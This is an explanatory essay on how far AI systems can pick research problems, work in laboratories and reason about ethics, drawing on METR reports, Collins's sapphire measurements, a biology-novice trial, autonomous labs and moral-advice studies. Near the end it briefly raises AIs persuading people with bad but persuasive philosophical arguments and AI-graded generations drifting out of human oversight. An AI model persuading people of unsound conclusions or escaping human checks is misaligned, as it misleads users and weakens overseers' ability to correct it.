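METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, included some more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long skilled people take) that the model can complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original plot, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially in the updated version. *Robustness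 check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the rate of doubling by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models did worse on tasks that METR could not score automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

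The failure at designing tests is the closest thing here to evidence about choosing problems, because designing a useful test requires deciding which ability is worth measuring and what people would learn from the result. METR's researchers were again judging by their own taste, but they would also use the tests, so their opinion carries more weight than a resemblance to somebody else's paper.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. That may be because the models can't yet do this work, but OpenAI also has reasons to keep people in charge even if the models could.

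Developers will find choosing between research problems harder to train than the other parts of taste. GPT-4.1 learned to compare methods from 6,000 pairs in which one method had clearly won. No similar dataset shows which of two research problems was the better use of five years, and in most cases nobody pursued the alternative.

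## What happens when the answer must come from a laboratory?

An AI researcher who tries a new training method usually has a score within hours. A physicist or biologist can finish an experiment and still not know what the result means, because a failure may be due to the idea or to the person who did the experiment. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement that left physicists in this doubt for about twenty years.

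A small sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating, at a pitch too high for people to hear. Its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. The ringing time, in which the vibration shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size, is Q/(πf) seconds, where f is the frequency in hertz. Physicists planning better gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q, because such a mirror's own vibrations are less likely to mask a signal. A team at Moscow State University reported a Q of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature, which means a ringing time of about 53 minutes at 40,000 hertz. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had achieved a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, which means less than seven minutes at the same frequency.

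The hard part was holding the crystal without draining its energy. Experimenters hung it from a loop of thread or wire in a vacuum chamber, and the loop, its clamp and the remaining air all absorbed some of the vibration. The losses combine as follows:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(support)

Here Q(support) is the reading that a perfect crystal would give in the same apparatus. If the crystal's Q is 4 × 10⁸ and the support's is 5 × 10⁷, the reading is about 4.4 × 10⁷. A crystal with half that Q would give 4.0 × 10⁷, so the reading depends mostly on the support. Nearly every mistake lowers the reading. A high reading was therefore good evidence that the crystal was good, but a low one could mean a poor crystal or poor technique.

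### Grease, silk and patience

In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, then a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them, but they still believed him. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of more than 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

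The Glasgow physicists had learned several things from watching him. He used fine silk thread where they had used steel piano wire, and he hung the crystal on a very short loop. He spent half as long pumping air out of the chamber, because he could learn most of what he needed from a poorer vacuum and fit in more runs. He greased the thread by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. This worked only for people with the right kind of skin, and the physicists began to record in their notebooks whose grease they had used. Above all, he was patient. They would have accepted a reading after getting the same value all morning, but he would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

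Some of this was already in print. The Moscow team's book had a drawing of a very short suspension, which a reader could easily take for a simplified sketch, and it recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. But readers couldn't learn from the book how much fat was enough. One experimenter told Collins that he could "sort of tell" from the band of grease left on the crystal. As with the TEA laser, reading could have narrowed the possibilities, but someone would still have had to try the remaining ones.

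### Why trust came before success

Collins found that trust can lead scientists to repeat a result, as well as follow from others having repeated it. The Glasgow group kept trying to repeat the result because they already trusted Checkhov, who could predict which changes to their apparatus would make things worse.

An invented example shows why this was reasonable. Suppose a physicist gives a reported result a 50 per cent chance of being real, and expects to fail on 95 per cent of her attempts even if it is. After 20 failures, she should lower her estimate to about 26 per cent. If she had started at 95 per cent, because she had worked beside the person who reported the result, she would still be at about 87 per cent and might well carry on. But if she expected a real result to appear on half of her attempts, 20 failures would reduce even a starting estimate of 95 per cent to about one in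 55,000. She therefore needs to know both how far to trust the source and how hard the experiment is.

Collins suggested that authors should report how difficult their experiments were. For example, they could write that their first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. This would add a few lines to a paper, and a machine could use the figures as easily as a person could.

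A laboratory visit wasn't strictly necessary to repeat the Russian measurement. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had done so independently, using tungsten wire. But groups in several countries had failed for years, and the visits gave Glasgow the skill and a reason to persevere.

### Questions that reading cannot settle

Commenters on AI forums have argued that even a very capable AGI could not learn from human writings how to cure cancer or build a fusion power plant. They contrast these problems with building bridges or treating infections, where people can experiment cheaply, in reality or in simulation. They say the AGI would need permission to build thousands of robotic laboratories and fill the gaps in human knowledge with its own experiments.

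When the existing evidence fits more than one answer, even a more intelligent reader needs an experiment to decide between them, though such a reader may be better at designing one. Nobody knows how many open questions are like this. Some may already be answerable by combining findings from papers that no one has read together.

The machine could also ask people to run the experiments and report back, which is much cheaper than building robots to run them. Its success would then depend on whether it can guide someone through the physical work, and on whether that person notices and mentions the right things.

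### Novices with and without a language model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind of guidance. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone worked alone on five biology tasks, with a goal for each but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

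The main measure was how many people completed all three of the core tasks.

| Completing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people out of 77 succeeded in one group and five out of 76 in the other. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the paper from Active Site, which ran the trial, points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the comparison. The group with models did slightly better on finer measures, with a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and a lead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range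 from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 may have helped somewhat, but they fell far short of turning novices into competent experimenters.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to the models came to find them less helpful, while people without access became more confident that a model would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text can. The Glasgow physicists would probably agree, since they learned how much care to take by watching someone else. The models also often had no pictures to work from, because 40 per cent of the people with access never uploaded one.

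One result counts against the idea that tacit knowledge was the main barrier. Experts had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Many readers thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing advanced biology. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

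Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on a task that began with planning on a computer, where participants had to choose the right components from a list and a suitable method for combining them before doing any work by hand. In the original analysis, nearly everyone who requested materials had requested the right ones, so the high failure rate seemed to be due to poor manual skill. But many people had requested wrong components along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted what each person used in their last attempt.

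| Participants with access to models | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were at the bench. The other 17 had a workable plan and still failed, so practical skill mattered too. The 41 per cent success rate may also overstate the novices' practical skill, because people who planned badly might have been worse than average at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how those people would have done with a correct plan.

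The models often gave wrong advice about the planning, even though it depended entirely on written information. These errors came from poor explicit reasoning, not a lack of tacit knowledge. The novices made the problem worse because they could not recognise bad advice that an expert might have caught before wasting a week.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, and give good advice more reliably even when the question is badly written. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. That seems likely for people who failed at planning, but it is less clear for the 17 who failed with a workable plan, and only another trial with people in a real laboratory could settle it.

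### From hypothesis to robot and back

Another way to deal with unskilled hands is to do without them. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results help the software to choose the next one. Engineers call this a closed loop. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, built such a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to study baker's yeast. It works in five steps:

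1. A program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns, and links them to measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses.
2. The software picks the hypothesis with the strongest statistical support for each amino acid under study, and a second substance to serve as a control.
3. A language model designs an experiment to test the hypothesis and turns it into instructions that the machines can execute.
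4. Robots mix the ingredients, grow the yeast and measure both its growth and its chemistry.
5. The software analyses the results and stores them in a database, where they can suggest a new hypothesis.

One hypothesis was that the amino acid arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine. Caffeine alone reduced growth by about 53 per cent, and arginine alone had little effect. Together they reduced growth considerably more than their separate effects would explain, and the control substance reduced it less.

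The loop also produced a revised hypothesis. Data from an experiment on a different acid suggested that aminoadipate would protect yeast from formic acid. When the robots tested this, it did, at least partly. However, the software had also predicted that aminoadipate would build up inside the cells, and the measured amount fell. So the prediction about growth was right, but the reason behind it may have been wrong.

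Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, says in Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) that the system can actively generate new scientific knowledge. The arginine result supports her claim, but the system's predictions were not very good. Of nine hypotheses about how well yeast would resist some stress, three came out in the predicted direction, three came out in the opposite direction, and three were inconclusive. Tossing a coin would predict the direction of the six clear results equally well on average. Six results are too few to judge by, but on this evidence the knowledge came more from the experiments than from insight in the hypotheses.

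People still prepared solutions and reference samples, carried some of the plates between machines, moved files between computers that were not connected, and reviewed each proposed experiment for safety.

### Thirty-six thousand reactions

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a loop in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells and robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. Over six rounds they tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein to 40 per cent below the best earlier result. The model improved most after it gained access to the web, relevant papers and a computer for analysing data, so it was combining other people's knowledge with its own trials.

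In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao of OpenAI says that designing the best experiment is usually a "hard-hard problem", since a solution is hard both to find and to verify. The team therefore chose a question that was easy to check, using a protein that glows green so that a machine could measure how much of it each mixture had made. OpenAI has shown the saving only for this protein and one production system.

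Experienced staff still handled the ingredients and improved the procedures. GPT-5 once included so many ingredients in a mixture that it specified a negative amount of water. The technicians noticed and ran the experiment at a slightly larger volume. A person at the bench can make this kind of fix with little thought, but a robot following the instructions literally would have had to stop.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials from powders, runs overnight with no one present. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that it gets through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the system wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the engineers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button. People still set the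 direction of the research.

Some robots may come to need less of this help as they gain experience. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that uses experience from its earlier physical runs in later ones, without further training of the underlying model. This is a modest form of learning through practice. The paper shows that the approach is feasible in a real laboratory, but that is still far from being able to judge by eye how much grease is enough.

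### What a successful experiment leaves open

A robot can run an experiment correctly and people can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the robotic laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a correction in January 2026 revised the paper's claims on both points. The robots had done a great deal of real work, but telling a new material from a known one takes expertise in reading the measurements.

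Explanations are even harder to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an experiment can show whether a result occurred without testing the model's explanation for it. With the yeast that survived formic acid, for example, the researchers noticed the problem only because they had also measured the inside of the cells. If a model had measured only growth and written a fluent explanation, readers would have had no reason to doubt it. To test the explanation, somebody has to work out what else it implies and do another experiment.

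Choosing that experiment seems to be where current models are weakest. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an agent receives everything the scientists knew at some point and has to decide what to do next. The best two of five leading agents, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. Taken together, the agents met 47 per cent of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21 per cent of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

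In one task, a compound that killed cells also set off an early chemical signal, and nobody knew whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to find out, but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to put first whichever experiment could tell a cause from a correlate, its score on the task rose from 20 to 75 per cent. One-sentence hints reversed the central decision in all five tasks where the researchers tried them. As with the physics question about anomalies, the models had the relevant knowledge but needed a hint from someone who knew the answer.

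These results need some caution because Reilly and colleagues work for a company that offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, and it benefits if the models appear to need more training. They also judged the agents against what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent that chose differently could have been right, as in the comparison of research proposals with published papers.

### Why learning is slower than in mathematics

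A model learning to prove theorems can attempt a proof, run the proof checker and try again within minutes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) notes that a biomedical test is slow and costly, and gives only part of the answer. Slowness, cost and incomplete results each limit learning in a different way.

Cost limits how many trials anyone can run. METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial with novices at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. A team of four spent more than a year on it to answer one question about models that their developers had already replaced by the time the results came out.

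Laboratory delays limit how many times a model can use one result to choose the next experiment. GPT-5's six rounds took at least two months, an average of at least ten days each, while the model needed about an hour per round to analyse the results and propose new mixtures. Eliminating that hour would have shortened each round by less than half a per cent. Faster thinking would help far more if it led to better choices, so that the model reached the same saving in two rounds instead of three.

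Finally, a laboratory result often has several possible explanations. A proof checker identifies the line at which a proof fails, but a low reading from a sapphire crystal could be due to the crystal, the thread, the clamp or the grease. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of ordinary laboratory work. Statistical noise can also hide a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because success was so rare, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

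Robots can reduce the cost of each test, and better designs can make each one more informative. Neither shortens the wait much when the process under study is slow. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug has to last long enough for untreated patients to get worse. A model might identify an early sign of decline that would let doctors end trials sooner, but they would first need to follow patients for years to confirm that the sign predicts what happens to them.

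## Do questions in ethics and philosophy require lived experience?

No experiment will show whether a man should forgive the brother who cheated him, or how much people owe to generations not yet born. Many people think that only someone who has lived a human life can answer such questions well, and the idea is old. Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that young men become good at geometry, but that nobody expects one to have practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do. He said this was because practical wisdom concerns particular cases as well as general truths, and people learn about particular cases only through long experience.

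Aristotle argued that young people can excel at mathematics but lack practical wisdom, because they have not had time to meet many particular cases. If he was right, the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are weak evidence that the same systems can judge well how to live. But a language model has read about more marriages, betrayals and lawsuits than anyone could live through. That reading could supply much of what experience provides if experience mainly makes people familiar with many cases, but no amount of it will be enough if experience gives them something that no description contains.

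Aristotle also advised people to heed the unproved opinions of the old and experienced as much as proofs, because "experience has given them an eye". A person's age is at least some evidence of experience, but a model's confident tone is not.

### What Mary learns when she leaves the room

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson devised a thought experiment about what experience might add to knowledge of the physical facts. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that since she already knew all the physical facts, she must have learned a fact that is not physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes this as one of the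 most discussed arguments against physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary learns no new fact. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* explains that, on their view, she gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it when she sees it. This applies Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that to experience. *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (Raymont 1999) defends Jackson against this reply. A common objection to the reply is that Mary knows what it is like to see an exact shade of red while she stares at it, but a minute later she may be unable to imagine that shade or tell it from the next one on a paint chart. She seems to have had the knowledge without the lasting ability.

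Suppose someone asks a machine that feels nothing whether a day of severe pain is worse for a pig than a year in a cramped crate. If Jackson is right, the machine lacks a relevant fact, namely how severe pain feels. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, it may have all the facts but cannot imagine the pain, so it needs another way to answer, such as measuring how hard pigs will work to escape each condition. On either view, it can use everything people have measured or reported, just as a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can learn from her patients that it hurts more than a broken finger.

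People also have to judge experiences they have never had, such as a pig's pain. They study the pig's behaviour and nerves and reason by analogy with their own pain. A machine can study the same evidence, but it has only people's reports of pain to compare it with. Those reports may be good enough for comparing one pain with another. They are much less helpful for deciding whether an AI system is conscious, because a model trained on human writing can produce fluent descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any.

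In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers a more basic worry, that an AI unable to feel pain might not recognize that pain is bad. He replies that models pick up human intuitions from their training data, and that current models already describe pointless, intense pain as bad. He adds that if answering some question does require consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to answer it.

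The first reply works for judgements that nearly everyone shares. It helps less with open questions, such as how many mild headaches would be as bad as one day of torture, because the model learned from people whose intuitions differ. The second reply requires developers to know whether they have built a conscious system, which is also an open question. It also requires them to create a system that could suffer so that they can ask it about suffering.

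### Choices that change the person who makes them

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are a problem even for people deciding about their own lives. The usual advice for a hard choice is to calculate the expected value of each option:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value to the person choosing. A woman deciding whether to have her first child may know the probabilities fairly well. But Paul argues that she cannot assign the values, because she cannot know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one. Having the child may also change what she cares about, so it is unclear whether she should use her present values or her later ones.

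An AI system could ask many parents, and their reports would help with the first difficulty. Suppose 10,000 parents rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The average is then accurate to within about 0.04 points, but any one parent's rating could easily be anywhere from 2 to 10. Another million reports would hardly narrow that range. Finding parents who resemble her might narrow it more. If the standard deviation among them is 1, the likely range shrinks to between 4 and 8. A system with detailed records could find such parents better than her friends can.

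More reports don't solve the second difficulty. Paul compares such choices to becoming a vampire. Every vampire recommends it, but they all have a vampire's tastes, and someone who loves sunlight and garlic may not want to become a creature that prefers blood. Parents who say they are satisfied have likewise been changed by parenthood. They don't learn from having children whether a childless person's present values should count for more than her future ones, so the machine lacks little here that a parent could supply.

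### A moral compass from the nursery

Collins has a different reason for thinking that a machine must live among people. He thinks it lacks an upbringing, and that making it conscious would not fix this. He imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and whose only contact with the world is the internet. The baby is conscious but, like a language model, would find every possible opinion there and no stable world.

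Collins speculates that ordinary children get their first idea of truth from learning names. Everyone in the family calls a rattle a rattle every time. If the names kept changing, the child could not learn language or the difference between true and false. He thinks this sense of truth is the first part of a moral compass, and that it develops because a family restricts what the child encounters. People with extreme values usually remain on the margins of society, but online they can attract followers and money, so the amount they write is a poor guide to what most people accept.

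Collins calls developers' later corrections to a model "retrospective socialisation". He cites a report in Time that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to a firm in Kenya, where workers labelled the toxic ones. He thinks a machine would have to grow up in a family to get a humanlike moral compass, much as researchers once tried to raise the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky to use language. He admits that even this might fail.

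Collins's account helps explain why an early model could invent book titles and present them as real. It is weaker as an argument about open moral questions. A good upbringing teaches a child the values of her society, and those may be wrong. Children in slave-owning families had this kind of upbringing too, and many grew up thinking slavery acceptable. People who disagree about what they owe to future generations have usually all had the upbringing that Collins thinks the machine lacks, so it does not settle the question for them.

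A moral compass includes caring about what is right as well as knowing it. A con artist, for example, may understand what honesty requires. Retrospective socialisation could similarly produce a model that gives good answers to moral questions but does not reliably act on them, and tests of its advice would not reveal this.

### Machines against the Ethicist

AI systems have done well in those tests. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by university undergraduates.

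Danica Dillion and colleagues then set a more demanding test, comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its lead.

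*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from his advice column, all published after GPT-4's release. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Most readers of an advice column are not experts in ethics and might miss a subtle mistake, so the study recruited a panel of academics and clergy as well as business students and members of the public. People who rated single pieces of advice without knowing the source found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. People who saw both chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them compared the two, so the result does not rule out a clear expert preference for either.

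In a second experiment with 642 members of the public, Meincke and colleagues varied what people knew. Those who saw only the dilemma wanted advice from an AI 27 per cent of the time. Those who read both answers preferred the AI's 47 per cent of the time when the sources were labelled and 54 per cent of the time when they were not. Part of the increase from 27 to 47 per cent may come from a change in the question, because the first group was asked whose advice they would want and the second which advice was more useful. The difference between 47 and 54 per cent is easier to interpret because only the labels changed.

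In four of the dilemmas, people liked the AI's advice less after reading it. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah gave clear instructions, while GPT-4's replies were more abstract. Four dilemmas prove little, but Aristotle would have expected a system that learned about life from books to be better at general remarks than at saying what to do in a particular case.

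These ratings don't show whether the advice was right. In mathematics, a checker can reject a beautifully written proof, but here the only test was whether readers approved, and readers respond to style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explains the high ratings in Aharoni and colleagues' study, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate good advice from good writing. Even if they had, the ratings could still reflect a mistake that readers shared. In a society that accepted slavery, readers might have rated advice to return a runaway slave very highly.

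### Finding the considerations and weighing them

Most other tests of moral ability have a similar limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers evaluating models' ethical competence and found that they focused mainly on whether models matched human judgements. *Position* (2026) calls this the moral value problem and distinguishes it from whether a model can reason well about what people ought to do.

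MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how models reason about moral dilemmas. Philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and an automatic judge checked how many of them a model's answer included. Even leading models covered only about 60 to 75 per cent. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argued that it was unfair to compare an answer with the full list, because nobody fits every relevant point into one answer. They instead gave models the same task as the philosophers, which was to write the list.

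| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's list | Covered by its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The philosophers also missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of theirs. GPT-5.4, which had the largest advantage, helped count these points. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that points should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

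Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier tests suggested. They make a good case for this, but only for noticing relevant considerations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable one. It seems more likely that listing considerations is the easy part of moral reasoning than that small models already reason about ethics nearly as well as large ones. Someone can list honesty, loyalty and the risk of harm for almost any dilemma and still not know which should take priority in a particular case, just as Ryle's chess pupil can know the maxims and still play badly.

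Models seem less reliable at telling what matters in a particular case. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that a model may discuss moral concepts well but apply them inconsistently. Zhu and Lazar describe another study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. People are prone to this too, but a person's friends may notice that she is angry and tell her to wait until morning, while a model's user may not know which detail affected the answer.

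### Accepting a moral answer without understanding it

If a model gave better moral advice than any person, should people follow it even when they cannot see why it is right? Philosophers have debated the same question about human advisers, calling it the problem of moral testimony. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a reliable friend that eating it is wrong, and simply believes her. Most people find this odder than believing a friend about train times.

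Hills allows that Eleanor might gain knowledge that eating meat is wrong by deferring to someone else. But she would lack moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why eating meat is wrong and to apply the same reasons to a new case, such as wearing leather. Hills thinks people should generally try to gain this understanding instead of deferring, partly because they need it to do the right thing for the right reasons.

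Her critics point out that deferring can be the decent thing to do. Paulina Sliwa notes that people sensibly ask for moral advice when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgement. David Enoch argues that if someone else is more reliable, a person who insists on deciding for herself puts others at greater risk for the sake of her own moral achievement. If she would get 70 of 100 such decisions right and her adviser would get 90 right, deciding for herself would lead to 20 more wrongs, and other people would suffer most of them.

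Enoch's argument seems right where the difference in reliability is known. Nobody can calculate the 90 per cent for a machine's moral advice, because there is no list of correct answers to check it against, and human experts can't supply one they agree on. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, she rated how strongly four duties applied to each possible response, then chose the best response. The program worked out a rule that fitted all her choices. It needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it could predict what its own teacher would advise.

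A model can help a reader meet Hills's standard by giving its reasons. If she can follow them and apply them to leather, she has gained understanding, even though a model wrote the explanation. She can also reject the reasons if they are bad. The standard is harder to meet when an argument is too long or subtle for her to judge, or when the model is better at persuading than at being right.

### Training for good philosophy

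Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about AI and philosophy, thinks developers don't know how to train a model to reason well about philosophical questions. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators did badly at the time. In both cases, the training data had too few good examples. But people understand how hands work, can photograph more of them, and can see at once when a picture has six fingers. In philosophy, they can't easily produce more good examples, have no explicit account of what makes reasoning good, and often can't tell whether an answer is an improvement. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as one would expect from his comparison, since mistakes in hands are easy to spot.

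One reader objected that people would notice if an AI were bad at philosophy and would not rely on it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that AIs may become very good at persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. The comparison with mathematics does seem to support him, since mathematicians all agreed that Wiles's first proof had a gap, while philosophers have argued for more than forty years without agreeing on whether Mary learns a fact.

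Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics lacks the feedback available in forecasting. Forecasters eventually find out what happened, and developers can train a model on older forecasts whose results are known. In ethics, people may reach a consensus, but that consensus could still be wrong.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks much of philosophy consists of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For instance, people agree that many ordinary acts of cruelty are wrong, but disagree about medical experiments on pigs. He suspects that such questions may have no objectively correct answer, in which case people will want an AI to extend their concepts as they themselves would on reflection. Teaching it to do so would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it science. This is close to Collins's view,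 although Carlsmith expects advanced systems to learn fairly easily how people reason about ethics. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to reason that way themselves.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One of his proposals relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The risk is that errors accumulate. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on sound standards, those standards have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, and the human philosophers may no longer be able to tell whether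 they have.

He prefers a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to those that did best. This would eliminate careless reasoners, but it could not separate two systems that differ only about ethics. Suppose one gives weight to the intuition that a surgeon must not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, and the other ignores it. They could score the same in physics, and someone would still have to choose between them by judging their moral philosophy.

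## When should an answer that cannot be checked be trusted?

Under Shulman's plan, people would trust an AI on questions nobody can check because it did well on questions that could be checked. A patient who accepts an experienced doctor's hunch reasons in much the same way. Psychologists have studied which human hunches to trust, and most of their findings also apply to machines.

### Regularity and feedback

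Gary Klein admired expert intuition, having spent much of his career studying people such as fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. Daniel Kahneman distrusted it, having spent much of his career documenting its mistakes. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), settled on two conditions that an expert's intuition must meet to count as skilled:

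- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that go with whatever the expert is judging.
- The expert has had an adequate chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback.

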